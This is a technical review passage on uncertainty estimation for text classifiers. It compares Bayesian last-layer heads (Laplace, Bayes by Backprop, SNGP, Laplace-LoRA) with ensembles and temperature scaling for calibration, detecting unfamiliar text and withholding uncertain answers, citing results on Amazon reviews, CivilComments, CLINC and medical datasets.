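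The small number of samples is an unlikely explanation. If the posterior had been wide, ten samples would have given a noisy average and lower accuracy. That happened when Seligmann and colleagues classified cell images into 1,139 classes. Accuracy was 8.3% with the point estimate, 1.0% with Laplace using ten samples, and 6.1% with Laplace using 100. On Amazon, ten samples matched the point estimate's accuracy to within 0.1 points. The sampled heads must therefore have been very similar, so averaging more of them would have given nearly the same result.

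The posterior on Amazon was therefore too narrow to matter, but the reason is unclear. The trained models, the covariance and the choice of $\lambda$ could each explain it, and neither group ran both procedures on the same trained model, which could have separated these explanations. For familiar text, though, a short calculation suggests that a Laplace head should have a narrow posterior with this much data.

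### How far a Laplace head can lower confidence

Take two classes, and let $p_i$ be the confidence of the prediction for training text $i$. If the logit variance $s_i^2$ is small, averaging over the posterior lowers this confidence by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,s_i^2$$

The variance is $s_i^2 = \phi_i^\top H^{-1}\phi_i$. Summing over the $N$ training texts gives

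$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top H^{-1}\phi_i \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda} \;\le\; d$$

The middle expression, which also appeared in the marginal-likelihood formula for $\lambda$, is the number of directions that the data determine. Each of its $d$ terms is below 1, so the average fall in confidence over the training texts is at most about $d/2N$, whatever the prior precision. The fall should be similar on new texts from the same source when $N$ is much larger than $d$.

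| Training texts | Largest average fall in confidence, 768 features and two classes |
|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.15 points |
| 25,000 | 1.5 points |
| 2,500 | 15 points |
| 250 | no effective limit |

The figures for small training sets are rough because the variances there can be large. With $K$ classes, the limit is $K-1$ times higher. A similar limit holds for a diagonal covariance and, less exactly, for KFAC.

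The Amazon and CivilComments training sets each contain about 250,000 texts. For Amazon, with 768 features and ratings from one to five stars, the limit is about 0.6 points. The point estimate was overconfident by 4.9 points on familiar reviewers, and the Laplace head reduced this by 0.1 points. Most of the overconfidence therefore probably comes from a source other than uncertainty about the last layer's weights, more likely the backbone, whose features may fit the training texts better than new ones.

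This makes Seligmann and colleagues' result on familiar text unsurprising, and it makes a large gain there hard to explain. A gain on shifted text is easier to explain because unfamiliar features can point in directions that few training texts cover. Daxberger and colleagues reported that Laplace compared especially well with other methods on the shifted test sets.

### Variational heads were more accurate and more overconfident

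Last-layer Bayes by Backprop raised accuracy on familiar Amazon reviewers from 67.8% to 73.0%, but average confidence rose much more, from about 73% to 86%. NLL became slightly worse despite the higher accuracy. Among new reviewers, accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, which WILDS uses to rank methods on this dataset, rose from 45.3% to 52.7%.

Weaker regularisation of the variational head may explain part of this. Its prior precision was 1, whereas the point estimate's weight decay of 0.01 corresponds to a precision of about 2,500 for 250,000 texts, if it acts as an ordinary penalty on the average loss. Seligmann and colleagues tested this on CivilComments by reducing the point estimate's weight decay. Its accuracy rose, but not to the level of Bayes by Backprop. They also tested whether the gain came from treating only the head as uncertain, but last-layer dropout and SWAG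 did not produce it on Amazon.

The results for iVON fit this explanation only on Amazon. iVON used the same kind of Gaussian as Bayes by Backprop, but with a prior precision of 500. Its accuracy and ECE on Amazon were close to the point estimate's. On CivilComments, its average ECE was 0.054, close to Bayes by Backprop's 0.056 and well above the point estimate's 0.012.

A larger comparison also found that a variational head harmed calibration. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned five encoders (BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), each in two sizes, on three tasks:

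- judging whether a review is positive, with film reviews for training and restaurant reviews as the new source
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with text of several genres for training and image captions as the new source
- choosing the most sensible continuation of a sentence, with a deliberately harder dataset as the new source

Xiao and colleagues ran each setting six times and drew 50 samples from the variational head. The head increased ECE compared with the unmodified classifier. On the new source for sentence continuation, it made fewer mistakes but usually became overconfident, much like Bayes by Backprop on Amazon. They suggest that a variational layer cannot capture uncertainty well when it is added only for fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

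Temperature scaling may easily correct the overconfidence on Amazon. For Bayes by Backprop, ECE and signed ECE had the same magnitude, so the head was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. A temperature above 1 should remove much of this error while keeping the higher accuracy, but Seligmann and colleagues did not try temperature scaling with Bayes by Backprop.

### Why ensembles of DistilBERT helped so little

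The deep ensemble lowered ECE on familiar Amazon reviewers from 0.049 to 0.040 and raised accuracy by 0.4 points. This small gain is less certain than the ensemble's interval of ±0.002 implies, because any two of the five ensembles shared four of their five members, which made their results similar. On CivilComments, ensembles of four lowered average ECE only from 0.012 to 0.010.

The same procedure worked much better on images. When Seligmann and colleagues classified animals in photographs from new camera locations, the ensemble cut ECE from 0.140 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2%. They doubt that training length explains the difference, since training took 84,000 weight updates on CivilComments and 97,000 on the animal photographs.

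Xiao and colleagues also found that ensembles of five models helped less than earlier work on networks trained from scratch suggested. Like Seligmann and colleagues, they suspect this is because the models share pre-trained weights, but neither group tested this by building an ensemble from encoders with different pre-training.

Ensemble members that share a starting point can still differ in useful ways. The five-member ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models also started from one pre-trained DistilBERT. On familiar reviewers, it reduced ECE from 0.128 to 0.079 and had the lowest NLL in the table. The LoRA ensembles of Wang and colleagues also improved accuracy from a shared start, on a much larger model. How members are trained therefore seems to matter too.

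The labels could be another reason. Star ratings are partly a matter of taste, and many of the mistakes on Amazon are probably on reviews that fit two ratings about equally well. With 250,000 training texts, separately trained models may make the same predictions for such reviews, in which case averaging them has no effect.

### Toxic comments: the average and the worst group

The point estimate was already well calibrated on CivilComments as a whole, so there was little room for improvement. WILDS also measures performance on groups of comments that mention particular identities, such as Muslims or LGBTQ people, and uses the lowest group accuracy as the classifier's score. The results for these groups look very different. The table shows averages over five runs or five ensembles.

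| Method | All comments: accuracy | ECE | Worst group: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 91.6% | 0.012 | 42.0% | 0.353 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.6% | 0.011 | 42.4% | 0.348 |
| Last-layer Bayes by Backprop | 91.8% | 0.056 | 53.7% | 0.362 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.6% | 0.010 | 41.9% | 0.349 |
| Dropout throughout | 91.8% | 0.007 | 32.6% | 0.417 |
| SWAG throughout | 87.7% | 0.152 | 44.8% | 0.197 |

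An accuracy of 42%, worse than a coin flip on a two-class task, is possible because WILDS defines the groups by true label as well as identity. One group might contain only toxic comments about a certain religion, for example. Grouping by true label also inflates the group's ECE, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier shows gaps between confidence and accuracy when its results are split this way.

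The worst-group figure of 0.353 is therefore good evidence that the classifier misses many comments of one kind, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are wrong. ECE for all comments that mention a given identity, both toxic and harmless, would be more informative about calibration.

The ranking of methods depends on whether ECE is measured over all comments or in the worst group. Dropout throughout the network had the lowest ECE over all comments and the highest in the worst group. With lower dropout rates, Seligmann and colleagues got worst-group results closer to the point estimate's, but never better. SWAG had by far the lowest worst-group ECE in the table, but only because it was less confident everywhere. Over all comments, it was underconfident by 15 points and less accurate than the other methods.

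Bayes by Backprop gained almost 12 points of accuracy on the worst group, while overall accuracy hardly changed. If that group consists of toxic comments, which is likely because they are the rarer class, the head may have labelled more comments as toxic. Lowering the point estimate's threshold for "toxic" might then have a similar effect.

### Small training sets

The limit of $d/2N$ suggests that a Bayesian head can help more when labels are few. Harrison and colleagues tested this by training VBLL heads on 10, 100, 1,000 and 25,000 film reviews from IMDB. They used OPT-175B's 12,288-entry vector for the last token as features and added two ordinary linear layers before the head. They repeated each setting three times and tested it on 25,000 other reviews.

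Both the standard and the generative VBLL heads had clearly lower ECE and NLL than an ordinary network when the training set was small. This is the most encouraging result for Bayesian heads on text, and it comes from a large decoder. It was published only as a chart, as were the results from Daxberger and colleagues. The experiment did not include temperature scaling or a Laplace head, so it does not show whether VBLL is the best way to get this gain.

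With ten labelled reviews, temperature scaling would be a weak baseline. If five of them were used to fit the temperature, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would have a 59% chance of making no mistakes on those five, and the fit would then fail. But Harrison and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the ten-review setting. If they used additional labelled reviews to do that, they could have fitted a temperature on those reviews too.

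Small medical datasets gave less consistent results. In *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024) used six English and French datasets, with 398 to 11,232 training texts each. The tasks included classifying the condition described in an abstract and judging from a discharge record whether a patient smokes. For each language, they tested a general encoder and one pre-trained on biomedical text, each with an ordinary head and a DropConnect head, and ran each combination ten times. They chose DropConnect over dropout and variational inference because it had the best average validation F1, which measures classification quality rather than calibration.

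The DropConnect heads tended to be better calibrated, but the dataset affected the scores far more than the head did. On some datasets, the general encoder with an ordinary head did best. The comparison did not include a temperature-scaled head, which is an important omission. DropConnect's logit variance does not depend on how much training data covers a text, so any gain in calibration could easily come from lowering confidence across the board.

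Sinha and colleagues also measured whether wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones, since a reviewer could then use entropy to look for mistakes. The table gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one.

| Dataset | General encoder: ordinary head | DropConnect | Biomedical encoder: ordinary head | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
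| MedABS | 62.5 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| MedNLI | 73.2 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| SMOKING | 75.8 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 74.8 |
| PxSLU | 65.4 | 65.1 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| MedMCQA | 65.6 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |
| MORFITT | 65.6 | 65.0 | 66.1 | 64.8 |

DropConnect improved the figure in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six. It helped on four of six datasets with biomedical encoders and on two of six with general ones. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of specialisation often combine well, but with so few datasets, the difference between the encoder types could be due to chance.

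### Comparisons with temperature scaling

Only two of these five comparisons included temperature scaling, and no Bayesian head clearly beat it in either. Daxberger and colleagues fitted the temperature and the Laplace head's prior precision on the same in-distribution validation texts, so the comparison was fair. They describe Laplace as competitive with temperature scaling. Their ensembles were also competitive, but those ensembles combined models trained by different methods, including some designed for distribution shift, so the result is poor evidence about an ordinary deep ensemble.

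In tests by Xiao and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by dropout throughout the network with ten passes, then ensembles of five, with the variational head last. They recommend temperature scaling because it had the largest effect and takes little compute.

Xiao and colleagues fitted each temperature on about 4,900 to 12,500 validation texts from the original source, and the methods generally reduced ECE more on the new source than on the original one. This agrees with Piccolo and colleagues' later finding that a previously fitted temperature still removed about half of the error on new datasets. A temperature fitted on only a few hundred labels would be less reliable.

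The choice of encoder and training loss also affected calibration. Among the smaller versions, ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to the lowest, on every task. The larger versions were better calibrated on new sources, though usually slightly worse on familiar text. For BERT, Xiao and colleagues also obtained lower ECE on familiar text with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. These options require no averaging at prediction time, so they are also reasonable baselines for a Bayesian head.

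Seligmann and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, which makes their best results hard to judge. On Amazon, the point estimate was overconfident at almost every confidence level, the kind of error that a single temperature corrects well. Temperature scaling might have achieved much of the gain from dropout with one pass through the backbone instead of ten.

Current models can be less well calibrated than DistilBERT was. Hu's four moderation models had an average ECE of 0.13, and the Llama-3.1-8B classifier of Xiang and colleagues had an ECE of about 0.18, compared with 0.012 for DistilBERT's point estimate on CivilComments, although the test sets differ. A Bayesian head should have the best chance of helping when a model is very overconfident and its training set is small, and the Llama classifier meets both conditions.

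## Do Bayesian heads recognise unfamiliar text?

A Bayesian head can recognise unfamiliar text only if the backbone gives that text features unlike those of the training texts. Even then, a simple distance between feature vectors gives much of the same information as the head's logit variance. The clearest success on text comes from SNGP, which replaces the linear head and also constrains the network before it.

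### Ranking texts by uncertainty

Calibration concerns the values of the probabilities. Two other uses of uncertainty depend only on the order in which it places texts. Out-of-distribution detection flags texts unlike the training data, such as a question about the weather sent to a banking chatbot. Selective prediction withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, usually so that a person can check them. Suppose a film review classifier labels five reviews:

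| Review | Confidence | Answer | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right | familiar |
| B | 0.95 | right | unfamiliar |
| C | 0.90 | wrong | unfamiliar |
| D | 0.80 | right | familiar |
| E | 0.60 | wrong | familiar |

The same confidence scores can be good at finding mistakes and worse than chance at finding unfamiliar text. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order, and a random order would give 0.5 on average. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in five of the six pairs that combine a wrong answer with a right one, so AUROC for finding mistakes is 0.83. The unfamiliar review has the lower confidence in only two of the six pairs that combine an unfamiliar review with a familiar one, so AUROC for finding unfamiliar text is 0.33.

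A risk-coverage curve describes selective prediction in more detail. Coverage is the share of texts that the classifier answers, starting with those it is most confident about, and risk is the error rate among those answers.

| Coverage | Reviews answered | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | 0% |
| 40% | A, B | 0% |
| 60% | A, B, C | 33% |
| 80% | A, B, C, D | 25% |
| 100% | all five | 40% |

The area under this curve is the average of the five risks, 0.197. A perfect order would give 0.130, and a random one 0.400 on average.

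Good calibration is little evidence that an uncertainty score is useful for finding mistakes. Halving every confidence value, for example, would ruin calibration but leave AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) compared nine uncertainty scores for a multilingual BERT classifier in five languages. ECE had almost no rank correlation with AUROC for finding mistakes (between −0.17 and 0.00). The area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that higher is better, had a correlation with AUROC of 0.57 to 0.80.

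### A limit on confidence far from the data

The main theoretical argument for Bayesian heads on unfamiliar inputs comes from *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). Hein and colleagues had shown in 2019 that scaling up almost any input to an ordinary ReLU classifier pushes its confidence towards 100%. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights keeps a two-class classifier's confidence below a fixed limit.

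A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\delta$, it eventually stays in one region, where its features are $\delta v + c$ for some fixed vectors $v$ and $c$. The constant $c$ matters less and less, so with mean weights $\hat{w}$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$\text{mean logit} \approx \delta\, \hat{w}^\top v, \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \delta \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}$$

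A point-estimate head uses only the mean, which grows without limit. In the probit formula, the standard deviation grows at the same rate and $\delta$ cancels:

$$\frac{\delta\, \hat{w}^\top v}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\delta^2\, v^\top \Sigma v}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\hat{w}^\top v}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

The numerator is at most $\lVert\hat{w}\rVert \lVert v\rVert$, and $v^\top\Sigma v$ is at least $s_{\min}^2\lVert v\rVert^2$, where $s_{\min}^2$ is the smallest variance that $\Sigma$ has in any direction. This gives the theorem:

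$$\text{confidence far away} \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}{s_{\min}\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right)$$

The limit is below 100%, but it can still be high. The table shows the formula's results for the film classifier with weights (2, 0) and $\lambda = 1$ when its features are multiplied directly.

| Features multiplied by | Ironic praise, point estimate | Ironic praise, Laplace | Plain praise, Laplace |
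|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 95.4% | 99.996% |
| No limit | 100% | 95.5% | 99.998% |

The Laplace head's confidence still rises with distance. It stays noticeably below 100% only for ironic praise, where the training data leave one of the weights poorly determined. The theorem's limit depends on the direction the data determine best, so here it is 99.998%. More training data would bring that limit closer to 100%.

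Kristiadi and colleagues tested the effect on images by training networks on two similar classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and then giving them random noise multiplied by 100. Average confidence on the noise was 98.9% for the ordinary network and 50.6% with last-layer Laplace, and AUROC rose from 0.11 to 0.995. The test gave the Laplace head an advantage, because they had also used random noise to choose its prior variance.

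The gain was much smaller on real images. For a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of house numbers, AUROC was 0.958 for the ordinary network, 0.961 after temperature scaling and 0.964 with last-layer Laplace. The method also failed once on noise, where a ten-class digit classifier with a Laplace head was 99.9% confident on average and had an AUROC of 0.10. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only two classes.

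### Why the theorem hardly applies to transformers

The theorem assumes fixed features from a ReLU network and an input that can be scaled up without limit. A text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be scaled in this way. Transformers such as BERT also contain attention and layer normalisation, which are not piecewise linear.

Layer normalisation matters most here, because it keeps the features bounded. It takes a vector of $d$ activations, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Before the factors and offsets are applied, every vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, or 27.7 for $d = 768$. A point-estimate head therefore has bounded logits too, and cannot reach the extreme overconfidence that the theorem rules out.

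The logit variance is bounded for the same reason, and an unfamiliar text can raise it only if its features point in directions that the training texts rarely cover. If all the learned factors are 1 and the offsets are 0, a text whose feature vector has 1% of its squared length in directions that the training texts never cover gains a logit variance of $7.68/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, this would reduce a confidence of 95% to about 82%. With $\lambda = 100$, confidence would fall by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

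### Feature collapse

The backbone determines whether the features of unfamiliar text point in new directions. In feature collapse, it gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as training inputs. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes detection as impossible in principle in this case. If 20% of unfamiliar texts have features identical to those of familiar texts, no head can exceed an AUROC of 0.90, because it can only guess in 20% of the pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar text.

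Classifier training does little to prevent feature collapse, because the loss rewards features that separate the classes and the backbone can discard anything else. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies networks trained together with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. It shows that, without constraints, the training objective pushes distant inputs onto the features of training examples. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that collapse may be why methods based on feature distance had not matched deep ensembles.

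Some collapse is useful, however. If a sentiment classifier gives a restaurant review the same features as an equally positive film review, it will probably label the restaurant review correctly. The head cannot detect that the review comes from a new source, but it may not need to abstain. Collapse is more harmful when none of the classes fits the unfamiliar text, as with the weather question sent to the banking chatbot.

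### How SNGP makes a head sensitive to distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. They start from the worst case. The training data contain no information about labels outside the training domain, so the safest prediction there gives all $K$ classes equal probability. If $r(x)$ is the probability that a text belongs to the training domain, the best worst-case prediction is

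$$p(y \mid x) = r(x)\, p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - r(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

A linear head is poor at estimating $r(x)$, because a logit depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes. Features far beyond the boundary produce high confidence even if no training text is nearby. SNGP therefore replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process, in which two texts with backbone features $h$ and $h'$ have logits with prior correlation $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$. The head works as follows:

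1. Multiply $h$ by a fixed random matrix $A$, add fixed random offsets $b$, and take cosines. This gives $D$ new features, $\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Ah + b)$. Liu and colleagues used 2,048 of them for BERT.
2. Train ordinary linear weights on the new features, together with the backbone.
3. Fit a Laplace approximation to those weights in the last pass over the training data.
4. For a new text, compute the logits and their variances and average the softmax.

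An SNGP head is thus a last-layer Laplace head that takes cosine features as input. To see what the cosines change, suppose 100 training texts have identical backbone features and a logit of 3, and the prior variance is 1. The table shows the predictions for texts at increasing distances from these training texts, assuming enough cosine features for an accurate approximation.

| Distance from training texts | Mean logit | Logit variance | Confidence from the mean alone | Confidence after averaging |
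|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.18 | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.70 | 86.1% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 50.8% | 50.7% |

Confidence falls to an even split, as intended, but most of the fall comes from the change in the mean logit. In this example, a point-estimate head on the same cosine features would do almost as well.

### Keeping distances through the backbone

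The distance between two texts' features is useful only if it reflects how different the texts are. SNGP's other change, spectral normalisation, is meant to ensure this. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen bound.

The supporting proof concerns residual blocks, which add a correction to their input. Suppose that for two inputs at distance $r$, the corrections differ by at most $\alpha r$, with $\alpha$ below 1. The outputs must then be between $(1-\alpha)r$ and $(1+\alpha)r$ apart, so the block cannot map two different inputs to the same output. But the guarantee becomes very weak over many blocks. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 12 blocks, the distance between two inputs may shrink by a factor of about 4,000.

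*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the journal version of the SNGP paper, acknowledges that strict distance preservation is impossible when the features have fewer dimensions than the input. It is probably also undesirable, because a very strict bound stops the network from learning much.

For BERT, Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation only to the pooler, a single dense layer between the last transformer layer and the head, and left the transformer layers unconstrained. They found that BERT's pre-training, in which it learns to fill in hidden words, already preserved distances well, and that further constraints might harm its predictions. But the pooler has no residual connection, so the proof does not cover it. Spectral normalisation limits how far a layer can stretch vectors but does not stop it from merging them, since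 a matrix of zeros also meets the limit.

### BERT on out-of-scope requests

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot. It contains 150 kinds of request with 150 training sentences each, plus 1,500 requests that belong to none of them. They trained the model only on the 150 kinds and tested whether its uncertainty identified the other requests. The table combines accuracy, ECE and AUROC from the journal version with prediction times from the original paper. Each result is an average of ten runs, and dropout and the ensemble each averaged ten predictions.

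| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, out of scope | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 10.4 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 17.4 ms |
| Gaussian-process head only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 18.9 ms |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 17.4 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 85.6 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 84.5 ms |

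SNGP reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 10.3% to 3.1%. It matched a deep ensemble of ten models within the run-to-run variation and took about a fifth of the time. The new head without spectral normalisation improved detection but tripled ECE, another sign that detection and calibration are separate qualities.

This is good evidence for the complete SNGP method on a small encoder, but weaker evidence for Bayesian averaging. The comparison did not include a point-estimate head on cosine features or a Laplace head on ordinary ones, so the gain could come mostly from the cosine features.

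The benefit of spectral normalisation also varies between tasks. In the journal version's tests, AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.946 for the ordinary network, 0.964 with the Gaussian-process head alone and 0.960 with full SNGP, which adds spectral normalisation.

The choice of uncertainty score mattered more than the constraint in that test. With SNGP, replacing the maximum class probability by the Dempster-Shafer score raised AUROC from 0.960 to 0.984. This score is

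$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes, logits of (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give 50% confidence, but $u$ is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.007 for the second. $u$ can therefore separate a text with no evidence for either class from one with strong evidence for both.

### Feature distance as a baseline

Mahalanobis distance uses the backbone's features without any posterior. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) includes it among its baselines for selective prediction. With $m_c$ for the average features of class $c$ and $C$ for the covariance of the features within classes, the squared distance to the nearest class is

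$$\min_c\; (\phi - m_c)^\top C^{-1} (\phi - m_c)$$

The logit variance of a two-class Laplace head has a similar form. If the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is replaced by its average $a$ over the $N$ training texts, and $M$ is the average of $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, then

$$s^2 \approx \phi^\top (N a M + \lambda I)^{-1} \phi$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance from zero instead of from a class average, with $\lambda$ added for stability. Both scores are large when features point in directions that vary little in the training set, and both fail under feature collapse. A Bayesian head should therefore have to detect unfamiliar text better than both maximum class probability and feature distance.

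Feature distance can be a weak baseline. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested it on Pythia-160M, a small decoder with no classification head, trained on general text. AUROC was 0.98 for Twitter posts but 0.35 for 4chan posts, which scored as more familiar than the kind of text the model was trained on. The average over five sources was 0.68, compared with 0.78 for perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the words, and 0.87 for a method that uses attention to combine the token features.

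### Recent tests with Bayesian LoRA

Two studies from 2026 tested posteriors over LoRA weights. In one, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues sampled logits from the posterior and scored texts by mutual information. Their sentiment classifiers detected unfamiliar news articles with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.81, and a news classifier detected unfamiliar film reviews with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. News and film reviews are easy to tell apart, so an AUROC near 0.8 is modest.

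They excluded the point-estimate model because it has no posterior, although its ordinary confidence would have been a useful comparison. The choice of prior precision mattered. On the sentiment tasks, using their estimate from before fine-tuning worked better than choosing the precision by marginal likelihood in all 34 runs. On news, the marginal likelihood did badly with few training texts but gave the best results with 4,096.

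*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) trained models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then tested them on film reviews and pairs of news sentences as unfamiliar text. SWAG over LoRA weights raised entropy compared with ordinary LoRA but still separated familiar from unfamiliar text weakly. Higher uncertainty is not enough for detection if it also rises on familiar text. The best method combined a posterior with updates restricted to a small fixed subspace, and the subspace improved detection through aleatoric uncertainty.

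### Withholding uncertain answers

For selective prediction on familiar text, the simplest score, maximum class probability, often works about as well as more complex ones. Khallaf and Sharoff trained their classifier on about 6,200 texts in five languages to separate simple from complex sentences. Withholding the 10% of answers with the lowest maximum class probability raised macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, from 0.81 to 0.85. No other score was clearly better at low rejection rates. Across all their measures, Mahalanobis distance was the most consistent.

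They then applied the classifier to encyclopedia articles and simplified Spanish news. With no answers withheld, macro F1 was about 0.68, compared with 0.83 on familiar text, and withholding answers helped less than it had there. Distance scores became unstable, and using them to decide which answers to withhold sometimes left a worse set of answers. Confidence averaged over 20 dropout passes held up comparatively well, but took about 21 seconds per test fold, compared with 1.6 for ordinary confidence and 5.8 for Mahalanobis distance.

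These dropout passes ran through the whole network, so the result does not show that a Bayesian head would be equally robust. Evidence on heads alone is less encouraging. In Sinha and colleagues' medical tests, a DropConnect head improved the ranking of mistakes in only half of the comparisons.

Selective prediction also needs a threshold for withholding an answer. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) sets it on notes that the model did not see in training, since training notes would make the model look too reliable. These notes still resemble the training notes, so on notes from another hospital the same threshold could withhold a different share of answers and leave a higher error rate among the answers the model gives.

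## Is it enough to treat only the last layer as uncertain?

A posterior over the last layer can do about as well as one over the whole network, but usually only after its variance is tuned on held-out labels. The most detailed comparison used multiple-choice questions and a Llama model with 7 billion weights. When the prior was set using the training data, a posterior over every layer's LoRA weights removed most of the overconfidence, while a last-layer posterior left most of it. When the prior was tuned on held-out questions, the two performed similarly, and temperature scaling did only slightly worse.

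### The practical case for the last layer

A linear head's posterior has a single peak, and extra samples from it take almost no computation. A posterior over earlier layers has neither advantage and doesn't always predict better. In Daxberger and colleagues' image tests, a posterior over every weight tended to underfit.

### What a last-layer posterior leaves out

The backbone's features are also estimates, and fine-tuning learns them from the same limited data as the head. If the backbone had a posterior of its own, the features of a text would vary with some covariance $C$. For small, independent variations, the variance of a binary logit would then be about

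$$\text{Var}(z) \approx \phi^\top S\,\phi + \hat{w}^\top C\,\hat{w}$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the head's weights. A last-layer posterior includes only the first term. For the film classifier with weights (2, 0), that term is 0.20 on plain praise. If the praise feature had a standard deviation of 0.5, the second term would be 2² × 0.5² = 1.0. A lower prior precision can inflate the first term to make up for the missing one, but this becomes harder as the training set grows. On the 250,000 Amazon reviews, no prior precision could have removed the overconfidence on familiar text.

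*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* raises the other objection, that a linear head can represent uncertainty only about which linear boundary is correct. Suppose the film classifier's training set also contains 100 ironic reviews without any praise, with features (0, 1), and 73 of them are negative. The data now determine both weights, at about 2 for praise and −1 for irony. A new review that combines praise and irony, with features (1.5, 1), gets a logit of 2 with a variance of only 0.25, so a Laplace head with $\lambda = 1$ gives it an 87% probability of being positive.

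Irony may reverse the meaning of praise, but a linear head has no weight for the combination of the two, so no sample from its posterior can represent this possibility. If the head had a third feature, the product of praise and irony, that feature would be zero in every training review. Its weight would therefore keep the prior variance of 1, and confidence would fall to 81%.

The paper's remedy is to make a hidden layer uncertain and keep the final weights fixed:

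$$\eta = V\,\text{ReLU}(Wx + b) + c$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ and $b$ are random, and $V$ and $c$ are fixed. Each hidden unit switches on at a boundary that depends on the random weights, so the possible class boundaries can bend. The distribution of the output $\eta$ can also be skewed, especially when a few rarely active units dominate it. The paper computes this distribution exactly, without sampling. On CIFAR-100, its calibration error was about 35% lower than that of the next best method tested, but this result is for photographs, not text. The method also treats the features below the hidden layer as fixed, so it would not help with feature collapse.

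### How Laplace-LoRA includes the earlier layers

To test their method, Laplace-LoRA, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in the ordinary way, with rank-8 LoRA matrices on the query and value weights of every attention layer and on the vocabulary layer. They then fitted a Gaussian to the LoRA weights and left the original weights fixed.

Because the logits are not linear in the earlier weights, the method uses a linear approximation around the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

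$$z(x, \theta) \approx z(x, \hat\theta) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

$J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the LoRA weights. The logits are then Gaussian, and since KFAC treats the layers as independent, their covariance is a sum over layers:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_\ell J_\ell(x)\, \Sigma_\ell\, J_\ell(x)^\top$$

The last-layer version keeps only the term for the vocabulary layer. Both versions predict by sampling logits from this Gaussian and averaging the softmax outputs. Yang and colleagues found that sampling with the full logit covariance worked better than the probit formula or the Laplace bridge.

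Memory is a problem even with LoRA. One of the two KFAC factors for a LoRA matrix is only 8 by 8, but the other can be 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the original weight matrix. Yang and colleagues store a low-rank approximation of the large factor and update it as new data arrive, without ever building the full factor.

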